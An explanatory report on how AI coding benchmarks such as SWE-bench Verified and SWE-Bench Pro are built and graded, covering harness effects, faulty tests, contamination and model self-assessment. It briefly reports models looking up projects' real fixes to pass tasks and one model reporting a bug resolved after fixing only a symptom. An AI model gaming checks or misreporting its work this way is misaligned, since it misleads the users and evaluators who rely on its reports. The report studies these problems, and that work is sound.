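# How AI coding skill is graded, and whether models can judge their own ability

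## What a grade of coding skill claims, and what would make it valid

A language model is a computer program that produces text, including code. Programmers now give whole tasks to these models, and several organisations publish grades of how well the models do them. Most of these grades come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring attempts. Others come from experienced programmers who review a model's code, or from a comparison with the time people need for the same work. A model can also produce an estimate of its own chance of success.

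The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives a typical grade. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.00%, having resolved 485 of 500 tasks, each a real problem from the records of an open-source Python project.

People use a score like that to support claims of very different sizes. The smallest is that the model's code passed the tests on 485 of these 500 tasks, which is nearly a plain record of what happened. A larger claim is that the model can fix real bugs, including bugs outside the set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* supports this with an example in which the model found the root cause of a bug in a popular package manager and fixed an edge case that the community's own repair had missed. A still larger claim is that the model works like a senior engineer, which Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark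 of 100 tasks, aims to test. Claude Opus 5 solves 62.1% of those tasks when the graders check only whether the code works, and 34.7% when the code must also pass a quality review.

All three percentages can be correct. The drop from 97% to 62.1% could have several causes because the tasks are different. Only the standard of acceptance changes between 62.1% and 34.7%.

### Some vocabulary

A repository holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. Users and developers report problems there as issues. To fix an issue, someone writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, and submits it for review as a pull request. A maintainer decides which changes the project accepts. Most projects also keep unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code and check the result.

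A language model on its own only turns one text into another, so it cannot open a file. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, writes in BLOG@CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that developers call the model many times, and it gathers more information from outside tools as it goes. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and budget. Vals AI deliberately chose a plain harness, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line. Snorkel AI uses the same one. In the Vals AI runs, Claude Opus 5 took a little under ten minutes and cost $1.29 per task on average.

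### From the claim to the number

Seven links connect a claim about ability with a published number and with what people then conclude from it.

| Link | What it is | In the grade of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability in question | Software engineering, or only the repair of reported problems |
| Sample of tasks | Problems that stand for the ability | 500 issues from 12 Python repositories |
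| Attempt | One run of the model inside its harness | About ten minutes with a command line |
| Grader | Whatever decides whether the attempt passes | Unit tests |
| Score | A summary of the verdicts | 97.00% |
| Human reference point | What the same tasks demand of people | An estimate of under an hour for 455 of the 500 |
| Conclusion about work | What someone believes or decides as a result | "It can fix real bugs" |

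A score can fail to support a claim about ability if nobody has first said which ability it is meant to measure. Such an ability is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains is a quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Someone therefore has to define it first. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found an explicit statement of the construct for only two of the eight benchmarks whose targets they examined. They had to infer the other six from the tasks, which leaves readers little to check those tasks against.

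The tasks in a benchmark may not represent coding skill evenly. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* that 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, the web framework Django. The set of tasks can also vary between evaluations that use the same benchmark name. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines (*SWE-bench Verified*).

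An agent may reach the answer in a way that needs little engineering skill. Scale Labs noticed that models such as Claude Fable 5 had begun to look up the projects' actual fixes, and it changed its *SWE Atlas* dataset to prevent this. Contamination, the presence of tasks or solutions in a model's training data, has a similar effect and is harder to detect. A grade can also understate skill if a model fails because its budget ran out. Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500 to give them more room to explore.

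Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* sets out the usual grading rule, under which a patch resolves a task if the tests that failed on the original code now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Such tests can accept a faulty patch. They can also reject a good one, because test writers usually derive them from the single solution that the project accepted. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues stress this weakness in *Position* (2026). An agent that solves the same problem may fail only because it named its functions differently.

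A score combines hundreds of verdicts into one figure, and readers can easily put too much confidence in small differences between scores. Claude Opus 5 leads the runner-up on the Vals AI leaderboard by 97.00% to 96.40%, a difference of three tasks out of 500. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took older results on the same 500 tasks from the benchmark's public leaderboard and compared each of the top thirty entries with its neighbour. A statistical test found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs.

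Percentage scores can also measure different things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for that newer model on a harder benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the score is a weighted total of points on a list of criteria, and any solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. The share of tasks with fully acceptable solutions could therefore be quite different from 49.1%.

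Comparing a model with people requires another estimate, of how long the work would take a person. For SWE-bench Verified, human annotators estimated that 91% of the tasks would take under an hour and only three would take more than four hours, so the 97% mostly describes short jobs. Estimates for long jobs vary widely. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of roughly 16,000 lines in 14 hours. Researchers thought the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At forty hours a week, that makes the model about six to nearly fifty times as fast.

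Claims tend to become broader at the last link, from score to conclusion. Shibaev and colleagues call the mismatch between measured scores and claims of general ability a "meaning gap", and they trace an example in which each step looks reasonable on its own. The developers of the model Qwen3-Coder reported eight coding-related results, five of them on repairing issues, and summarised them as exceptional performance in coding. An outside blog then declared that Chinese models were winning, based on one SWE-bench score of 67% against a rival's 54.6%.

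Good evidence for each step would still not be enough, as Reynolds argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026). Write C₁ for one inference, C₂ for the next, and C₂ ∘ C₁ for the two in sequence, and let Warr mean that the evidence is sufficient for the use in question. Then

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge\mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\not\Rightarrow\mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1).$$

Two sound inferences form a sound chain only if the first ends where the second begins. Both must concern the same system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, or someone must supply separate evidence connecting them. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to carry out in one day a migration that would have taken a team over two months. In the same passage, it reported that the model scored highest on FrontierCode. Both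 reports can be true, but they don't form a chain because the first concerns one kind of job on one company's code, while the second concerns a set of open-source tasks under a fixed grading scheme. Together they don't show that a higher FrontierCode score leads to faster migrations.

### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. Reynolds adopts the view from educational testing that validity belongs to the conclusion, never to the test alone. The same 97% can be good evidence about further issues from the same twelve projects but weak evidence about senior engineering. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) briefly defines several kinds of support that researchers look for.

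Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks represent all the important parts of the ability. A test of "software engineering" that consists only of bug reports has poor content validity, since engineers also design systems and review each other's code. Chandra notes that code review, debugging and transforming existing code have no commonly adopted benchmarks.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same ability. If a model has become better at software engineering by practising on Django issues, it should also become better at writing a missing Django function. Shibaev and colleagues tested nearly this with seven models that other groups had trained further to repair issues, raising their scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points. They gave the models three new kinds of Django task and a set of self-contained programming puzzles. In 28 comparisons with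 the original models, the further-trained models did worse in 18 and better in ten. The models were small by current standards, each had one attempt per task, and two sometimes failed only because they ignored the instructions. The result therefore counts mainly against claims for narrowly trained models. Shibaev and colleagues accept that leading general models, which improve on many benchmarks at once, offer better evidence of a real gain.

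Discriminant validity is the counterpart, and it requires a score to agree less closely with measures of other abilities. If a coding test ranks models in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz does, and just as closely as other coding tests do, it has not isolated coding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" ranked models so similarly that the two labels did not mark separate abilities. Their benchmarks did not include agents working in repositories, so the finding is only a warning for coding tests. They also acknowledge that the similar rankings may not be a flaw in the tests, since one general ability may drive performance on all of them.

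A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later result that matters. A coding benchmark has it if, in the following months, maintainers accept more of the pull requests written by models with higher scores. This is probably the most useful of the four for anyone deciding whether to use a model, and checking it requires data from outside the benchmark.

Two faults account for much of the invalidity in grades. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability, as when it never requires an agent to work out what the user wants. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability affects the score. In coding, the obvious example is the harness. Gorinova and colleagues collected results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of command-line tasks and found that its success rate ranged from 58.0% to 79.8% across nine harnesses. The scoring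 format can also affect results. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two benchmarks would rank models, a shared scoring format was a stronger predictor than a shared subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. More varied tasks help with underrepresentation, but they don't correct for a harness that suits one model better than another.

### The model's own estimate

Self-assessment is another way to find out what a model can do. Unlike a benchmark pass rate, which is an average, self-assessment can address the particular bug a user wants fixed. Claude Opus 5's 97% pass rate doesn't show which 15 tasks it would fail.

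The claim "I am good at Python" specifies no tasks and no standard of success, so hardly any result could show it to be false. "I have a 70% chance of fixing this issue so that the tests pass" is a prediction that can be tested. A single outcome reveals little about its accuracy, but about seventy out of a hundred such predictions should come true, and researchers can measure how far a model departs from that. A model can give its estimate before it starts or after it has finished. Anthropic describes a mistaken estimate given afterward in its account of the package-manager bug, where a competing model fixed only the surface symptom and then reported the bug resolved. This is a single anecdote from a competitor.

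The weaknesses of grading also affect measures of how well models judge their own work, because researchers have to check self-assessments against a grader's verdicts. A model's high confidence in a correct patch looks like overconfidence if the tests reject the patch, and its low confidence in a faulty patch looks like underconfidence if the tests accept it.

### Who relies on the grades

Liu and colleagues note that people use leaderboard ranks to choose and buy models, which is risky where neighbouring ranks are indistinguishable. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores to estimate when models will be able to do a given kind of work. They need benchmarks that can still measure improvement as models get better, but popular ones stop doing so. Vals AI, for example, no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because performance has reached the ceiling. AI laboratories use evidence about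 engineering ability when they judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Researchers have started to examine the validity of safety evidence too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines its construct, content and external validity, the last of which is the extent to which a finding carries over to other settings.

An error in a grade affects these users differently. Contamination inflates a score, so a buyer may pay for ability the model lacks, while a laboratory that trusts the score will be more careful than it needs to be. A poor harness lowers the score, so the buyer may pass over a good model, and the laboratory may conclude that a model is below a threshold it has crossed.

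## Which tasks the tests contain, and what surrounds the model

The publisher of a coding score chooses the tasks, the harness and the budget before any model starts work. These choices limit what the score can show.

### From single functions to whole projects

Early coding benchmarks consisted of small puzzles. According to JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, HumanEval (2021) has 164 problems, each of which gives the model a description and the first line of a Python function. Hidden unit tests then check the function the model writes. The answers are short and require no knowledge of an existing project.

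*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the puzzles with 2,294 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The best model tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. It had no tools, and a simple search program chose the files it could read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that programmers had screened for quality. OpenAI later explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped reporting scores on this subset because they increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

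The task sets of 2026 contain much larger tasks. In DeepSWE, a set of 113 newly written tasks, a solution takes about 5.5 times as many lines of code as in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. But models can soon solve nearly all the tasks in newer benchmarks too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

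### How an old bug becomes a task

A pull request that fixes a bug contains a solution and often a way to check other solutions, because careful developers add tests along with a fix. Jimenez and colleagues used such pull requests to produce tasks almost automatically, with a four-step procedure. One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, where a user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed when given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`.

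1. Collect past fixes. The researchers downloaded about 93,000 pull requests from the 12 projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed a test file. This left 11,407.
2. Split each fix in two. A script put all edits to test files into a "test patch" and everything else into a "gold patch", which serves as the reference solution. In the SymPy case, the test patch adds a check that `kernS` returns the right expression for the text that had caused the crash.
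3. Rewind the project to the moment before the fix. The issue's title and text become the task description, together with any comments that people posted before work on the fix began. Later comments could give the solution away.
4. Run the tests twice, first with only the test patch in place and then with the gold patch added. At least one test must change from failing to passing. The researchers also dropped tasks whose tests relied on functions that only the gold patch created, since an agent could hardly guess their names.

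Only 2,294 tasks remained, about one in forty of the original pull requests. For each task, an agent receives the issue and the old code but neither of the two patches. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code and the reference solution changes 33 of them, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

These filters also determine what kind of work the benchmark contains. A change can't become a task if nobody described it in an issue or if it came without tests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) argue that the requirement for tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs.

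### What screening removed

To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks to which at least one reviewer seriously objected. Some of the removed tasks had tests that might reject correct solutions, and 38.3% of all the tasks examined had descriptions that at least one developer considered too vague.

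Screening out vague tasks made the benchmark fairer but also less like an engineer's ordinary work. Brand and Denain point out that people who request software changes often describe them loosely and rely on the engineer's experience to fill in the rest.

It also removed most of the long tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the tasks they examined, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI included as many of the surviving long tasks as it could, but the finished benchmark has only 45. About one in eight long tasks was kept, compared with almost one in three tasks overall.

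Brand and Denain analysed the tasks that remained. The developers estimated that 39% of them would take under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Solutions change five lines of code on average in the first group and 14 in the second. Of all the tasks, 87% are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features and 4% are refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Five of the 12 projects supply more than 80% of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

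In 2025, before any model had come close to a perfect score, Brand and Denain wrote that such a score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. Claude Opus 5's score of 97% is evidence that they can, though contamination weakens it somewhat.

### What the current benchmarks set out to measure

AI companies now cite a wider range of tests when they present their models. In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues collected the nine coding benchmarks that appeared in the developers' reports on three leading models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The last column of the table shows the ability each benchmark is meant to measure, and whether its creators stated this or Berndt and colleagues inferred it.

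| Benchmark | Reported for | Tasks | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | All three | 113 long changes in 91 repositories | Software engineering (stated) |
| Terminal-Bench | All three | 66 jobs on the command line | Command-line use (inferred) |
| FrontierCode | GPT, Claude | 150 changes specified by maintainers | Coding (inferred) |
| FrontierSWE | Claude, Gemini | 34 projects, including scientific computing and AI research | Not analysed |
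| SWE Atlas | GPT (questions only) | 284 questions, test-writing jobs and refactorings | Software engineering (inferred) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude | 300 issues in nine programming languages | Software engineering (stated) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Claude | 619 JavaScript tasks with visual content | Bug fixing (inferred) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude | 1,865 changes in 41 repositories | Software development (inferred) |
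| Vibe Code Bench | Gemini | 100 web applications to build | Web development (inferred) |

Only two of the nine tests allow a comparison of all three models. Three benchmarks are labeled "software engineering", but one consists of long code changes, another of issue repairs, and the third of questions, tests and refactoring, so a model could plausibly do well on one and poorly on another.

Of the eight benchmarks whose scoring Berndt and colleagues analysed, seven report a pass rate. FrontierCode and SWE Atlas also report scores based on lists of quality criteria. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, uses an automated browser to test each application and reports the average share of user workflows that succeed.

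A pass rate counts every task equally, so readers need to know something about the tasks to interpret it. Berndt and colleagues checked what information the benchmarks give about each task, leaving out FrontierCode because its tasks aren't public and FrontierSWE because its launch post gave too little detail. Of the remaining seven, six name the repository and four name the programming language. Only two record difficulty: Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need to complete each task, and SWE-Bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. For the other five, a reader who sees a 70% score can't easily check whether the model failed the hardest 30% of tasks or a random 30%.

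Berndt and colleagues caution that they identified possible threats to validity but did not show that any benchmark is invalid. They didn't systematically audit how the creators validated their tests, and they note that a gap in their records doesn't mean validation was never done. The study is preliminary, and a single researcher extracted the constructs. It shows that readers often lack the information to judge a broad claim, which is a smaller problem than the claim being wrong.

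### Parts of the job with few tests

According to Berndt and colleagues, writing code that passes tests does not necessarily show that an agent can understand requirements, design software architecture, review code or maintain an existing system. Recent benchmarks test some of these skills.

SWE Atlas comes closest to testing the work that surrounds writing code. Some of its questions can be answered only by running the software and watching what it does. For the test-writing tasks, the grader runs the agent's tests on working code, then deliberately breaks the code and runs them again, and the tests must fail the second time. A language model also checks each answer against expert-written criteria. In May 2026, Scale Labs reported that the best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 43.5% of the tasks. On the refactoring tasks, every model would have passed between 60% and 80%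 if only automated tests had counted, but the models often left duplicated or obsolete code behind, and their pass rates on the criteria were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

ProgramBench requires some design, since the agent has to decide how to structure a whole program, but its tests check only the program's behaviour, so a badly structured program could still pass. By June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, had reproduced 3% of the 200 programs well enough to pass at least 95% of their tests. Another benchmark, ITBench-AA, tests how well models diagnose failures in running systems. It has 59 incidents, each with alerts and error records, and Claude Opus 4.7 found all the causes in 46.7% of them.

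Maintenance is harder to test because its difficulties build up over time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on a series of requests in one repository, where their earlier changes remain, and the graders record when an agent breaks something that used to work. This is closer to maintenance than a set of unrelated repairs that each start from code people wrote.

Working out requirements and reviewing code are the least tested tasks. SWE Atlas deliberately leaves some instructions incomplete, but each task consists of a single message from the user, so an agent can't ask the user to clarify them as an engineer normally would. None of the nine benchmarks focuses on reviewing another programmer's proposed change.

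### Why a score belongs to a whole system

The harness affects a score by determining what the model reads. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues explain in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) that after each action, the harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the model the entire conversation again. Files and error logs pile up, but the model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). The harness decides what to shorten and when to stop.

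*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) isolated this effect by running one model under two settings of the same harness. The first setting kept the full conversation and ended the attempt when the context window was full. The second shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model repeated itself. With a small window of 20,480 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the model solved 43 of 169 tasks under the first setting and 72 under the second. With a window more than twelve times as large, it solved a similar number of the same tasks under both settings.

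A harness can also suit one model better than another. Brand and Denain found that some models often used the tools in Epoch AI's harness incorrectly and failed the task as a result. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in that harness, while its developer reported 57.6% in a different one.

Gorinova and colleagues conclude that comparing two published scores means comparing two systems, not two models. Their main evidence is the wide range of scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. They want leaderboards to require the exact harness version and at least one run in which something other than the model changes. Their argument is sound, but different organisations submitted those scores to a public leaderboard, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

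Controlled comparisons mostly find smaller differences. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of their benchmark. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference. Scale Labs' results are more informative about the effect of the harness because no model came close to a perfect score. Four models each scored between 1.5 and 5.5 points higher in their developer's own harness than in the plain mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 narrowly led Claude Opus 4.7 when each used its own company's harness, and Opus 4.7 narrowly led when both used the plain one. Both leads were within the margin of error, so the choice of harness alone could determine which company appears to be ahead.

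Time limits may account for much of the remaining disagreement. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench had run out of time. When they extended the limit, the slower of two harnesses closed a 20-point gap when running GPT-5.4, and narrowed a 30-point gap to five points when running the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

The harness often affects how many tokens a model uses more than how many tasks it solves. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most eight points, which could be due to chance with so few tasks, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain part of that gap. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found a similar pattern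 when they ran one model in 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but did not solve a significantly larger share of tasks.

### How much a larger budget helps

Token limits affect scores in the same way as time limits. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified together. Scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI now leaves the older results out of its main chart. Including them could have made unchanged models appear to improve.

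McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how token budgets affect scores at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave six models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Scores on Terminal-Bench kept rising well past the usual limit. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets and solved tasks that had been out of reach, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss part of the progress between generations. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version of the experiment they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which users can rarely provide.

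*BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that go beyond fixing bugs in a single repository, found that attempts that used more tokens did not reliably do better, and past a certain point the trend was flat or falling. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns how many tokens a model may use rather than how many it did use. Agents use more tokens on tasks that are difficult for them. Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text from the model as a typical successful one, because agents that were failing kept going. High token use can therefore be a sign that an agent is struggling, even where a higher limit would help.

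### Users buy the combination

One can reply that none of this matters much to users, because they always use a model as part of a product and so need a score for the whole system. Gorinova and colleagues accept that such scores reflect real use, but they object to relying on them exclusively and to crediting the result to the model alone.

The reply holds for a buyer who uses the product that was tested, but published scores often come from a different setup. On the leaderboard that Gorinova and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode and 58.0%, the lowest of the nine scores, in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. A buyer who saw the higher score and then used the model in Claude Code would be using a different system from the one that produced it. Products also change quickly. The five harness projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged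 between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and some updates install without asking the user.

The reply doesn't help those who need to assess the model itself, such as a laboratory deciding whether it has crossed a safety threshold, because other developers may later put the same model into a better harness. OpenAI raised this problem in 2024, when GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. It concluded that developers should repeat such evaluations as often as needed, even after training, because outside tools can make an unchanged model more capable.

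## How automated tests decide, and how often they are wrong

In SWE-bench, a patch must make the FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass and must not break the PASS_TO_PASS tests. The agent sees neither set, and one failure in either fails the patch. A patch that passes the FAIL_TO_PASS tests doesn't always solve the issue, because developers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular fix. When OpenAI described this procedure in 2024, it nevertheless took passing them to mean that the patch solves the issue.

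A test can reject a correct solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had asked for pylint's diagram generator to take account of type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added the feature wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the user's request never mentions. An agent that gives its function any other name fails with an import error before the tests have checked anything.

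Tests can also accept a faulty solution. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the reference solution converts it to text first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches from leading agents left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

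### What the errors do to a score

Let s be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of correct work that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong work that they accept. Then

$$\text{observed rate} = s(1-r) + (1-s)a.$$

The first term is correct work that passes, and the second is faulty work that passes. The table uses r = 0.10 and a = 0.20.

| True success rate | Correct work that passes | Faulty work that passes | Observed rate |
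|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 12% | 48% |
| 70% | 63% | 6% | 69% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

At a true rate of 70%, the tests misjudge 13 of every 100 attempts, failing seven correct solutions and passing six faulty ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the measured score is 69%. With the same error rates, they cancel completely at a true rate of two-thirds. Scores are too high for models below that rate and too low for models above it.

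The errors also shrink measured differences between models to 1 − r − a times their true size, or 0.7 times here. A true gap of 25 points, between 70% and 95%, appears as 17.5 points. A perfect model would score only 90%, so someone who sees scores level off near 90% could conclude that models had stopped improving.

The error rates r and a depend partly on how a model writes code, although the formula treats them as the same for every model. A model that makes the same choices as the original developers will lose fewer correct solutions. If r and a were the same for every model and added up to less than 1, test errors could never change the order of a leaderboard. But the order did change when Yu and colleagues regraded the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified with stronger tests. The leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, while the runner-up fell only from 77.4% to 65.4% and took first place.

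### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw a reviewer reported.

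They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular implementation, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One such task comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three separate problems with a function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often failed after making the fix they had been asked for. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

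The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had selected from those a capable model often failed. Over-strict tests are one reason for failing, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right about the 82 problems they found flawed, at least 16.4% of all 500 are flawed, since the audit left out the other 362.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many tasks in the full set have over-strict tests. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks, or 23%. To check the method, Aggarwal and Hu ran it on tasks that were clearly over-strict or clearly sound according to earlier evidence. It flagged 89% of the over-strict tasks and 4% of the sound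 ones, though borderline tasks are presumably harder to judge. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the benchmark's overall error rate at only 5–10%.

An over-strict test doesn't reject every correct solution, so 23% is not a value for r. To estimate r more closely, Aggarwal and Hu went through the top 30 submissions and collected 2,186 patches that had failed flagged tasks without breaking anything else. A language model loosened the test requirements that went beyond the task description, and 61% of the patches then passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45.

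That is an upper limit, because looser tests also let faulty patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches then passed. The top submissions had solved about 373 tasks on average, so 45 more would put r at roughly 11%, assuming the patches that originally passed were correct. The 0.10 in the example above is therefore plausible for this benchmark but probably somewhat high.

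### How OpenAI showed contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1, so the model's training data apparently covered the project's later history.

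To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw task-specific information out of the other model. A judge model rated how much GPT-5 obtained. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

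All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix when given a task's number and a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the solution from the task number alone.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. OpenAI also reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't say by how much. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Liang and colleagues in which models did worse on issues from outside the benchmark. The drop could be due to memorisation or to those issues being harder.

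Contamination can also reduce the effect of over-strict tests, because a model that remembers the original fix may also remember the names and values the tests require. OpenAI's reviewers found 82 of the 500 tasks flawed, and OpenAI called these extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 in the Vals AI run, so it passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Aggarwal and Hu list three ways an agent can meet a requirement that the description leaves out: guess it, infer it from the surrounding code or recall it from training. Only the last is contamination, and a pass doesn't show which one the agent used.

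### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents examined each task in its repository, where they could run the tests and look for conventions that might clarify an unclear instruction. A researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

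OpenAI sorted the flaws into four main types, which affect scores differently.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | They require details that the instructions leave open | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified instructions | They omit something the tests require and an agent can't reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
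| Misleading instructions | They point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Agents that follow them fail |

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis but could then use it, so the two reviews were not fully independent. The estimate could also be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

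If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks can therefore be passed, and low-coverage tests make passing easier. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%.

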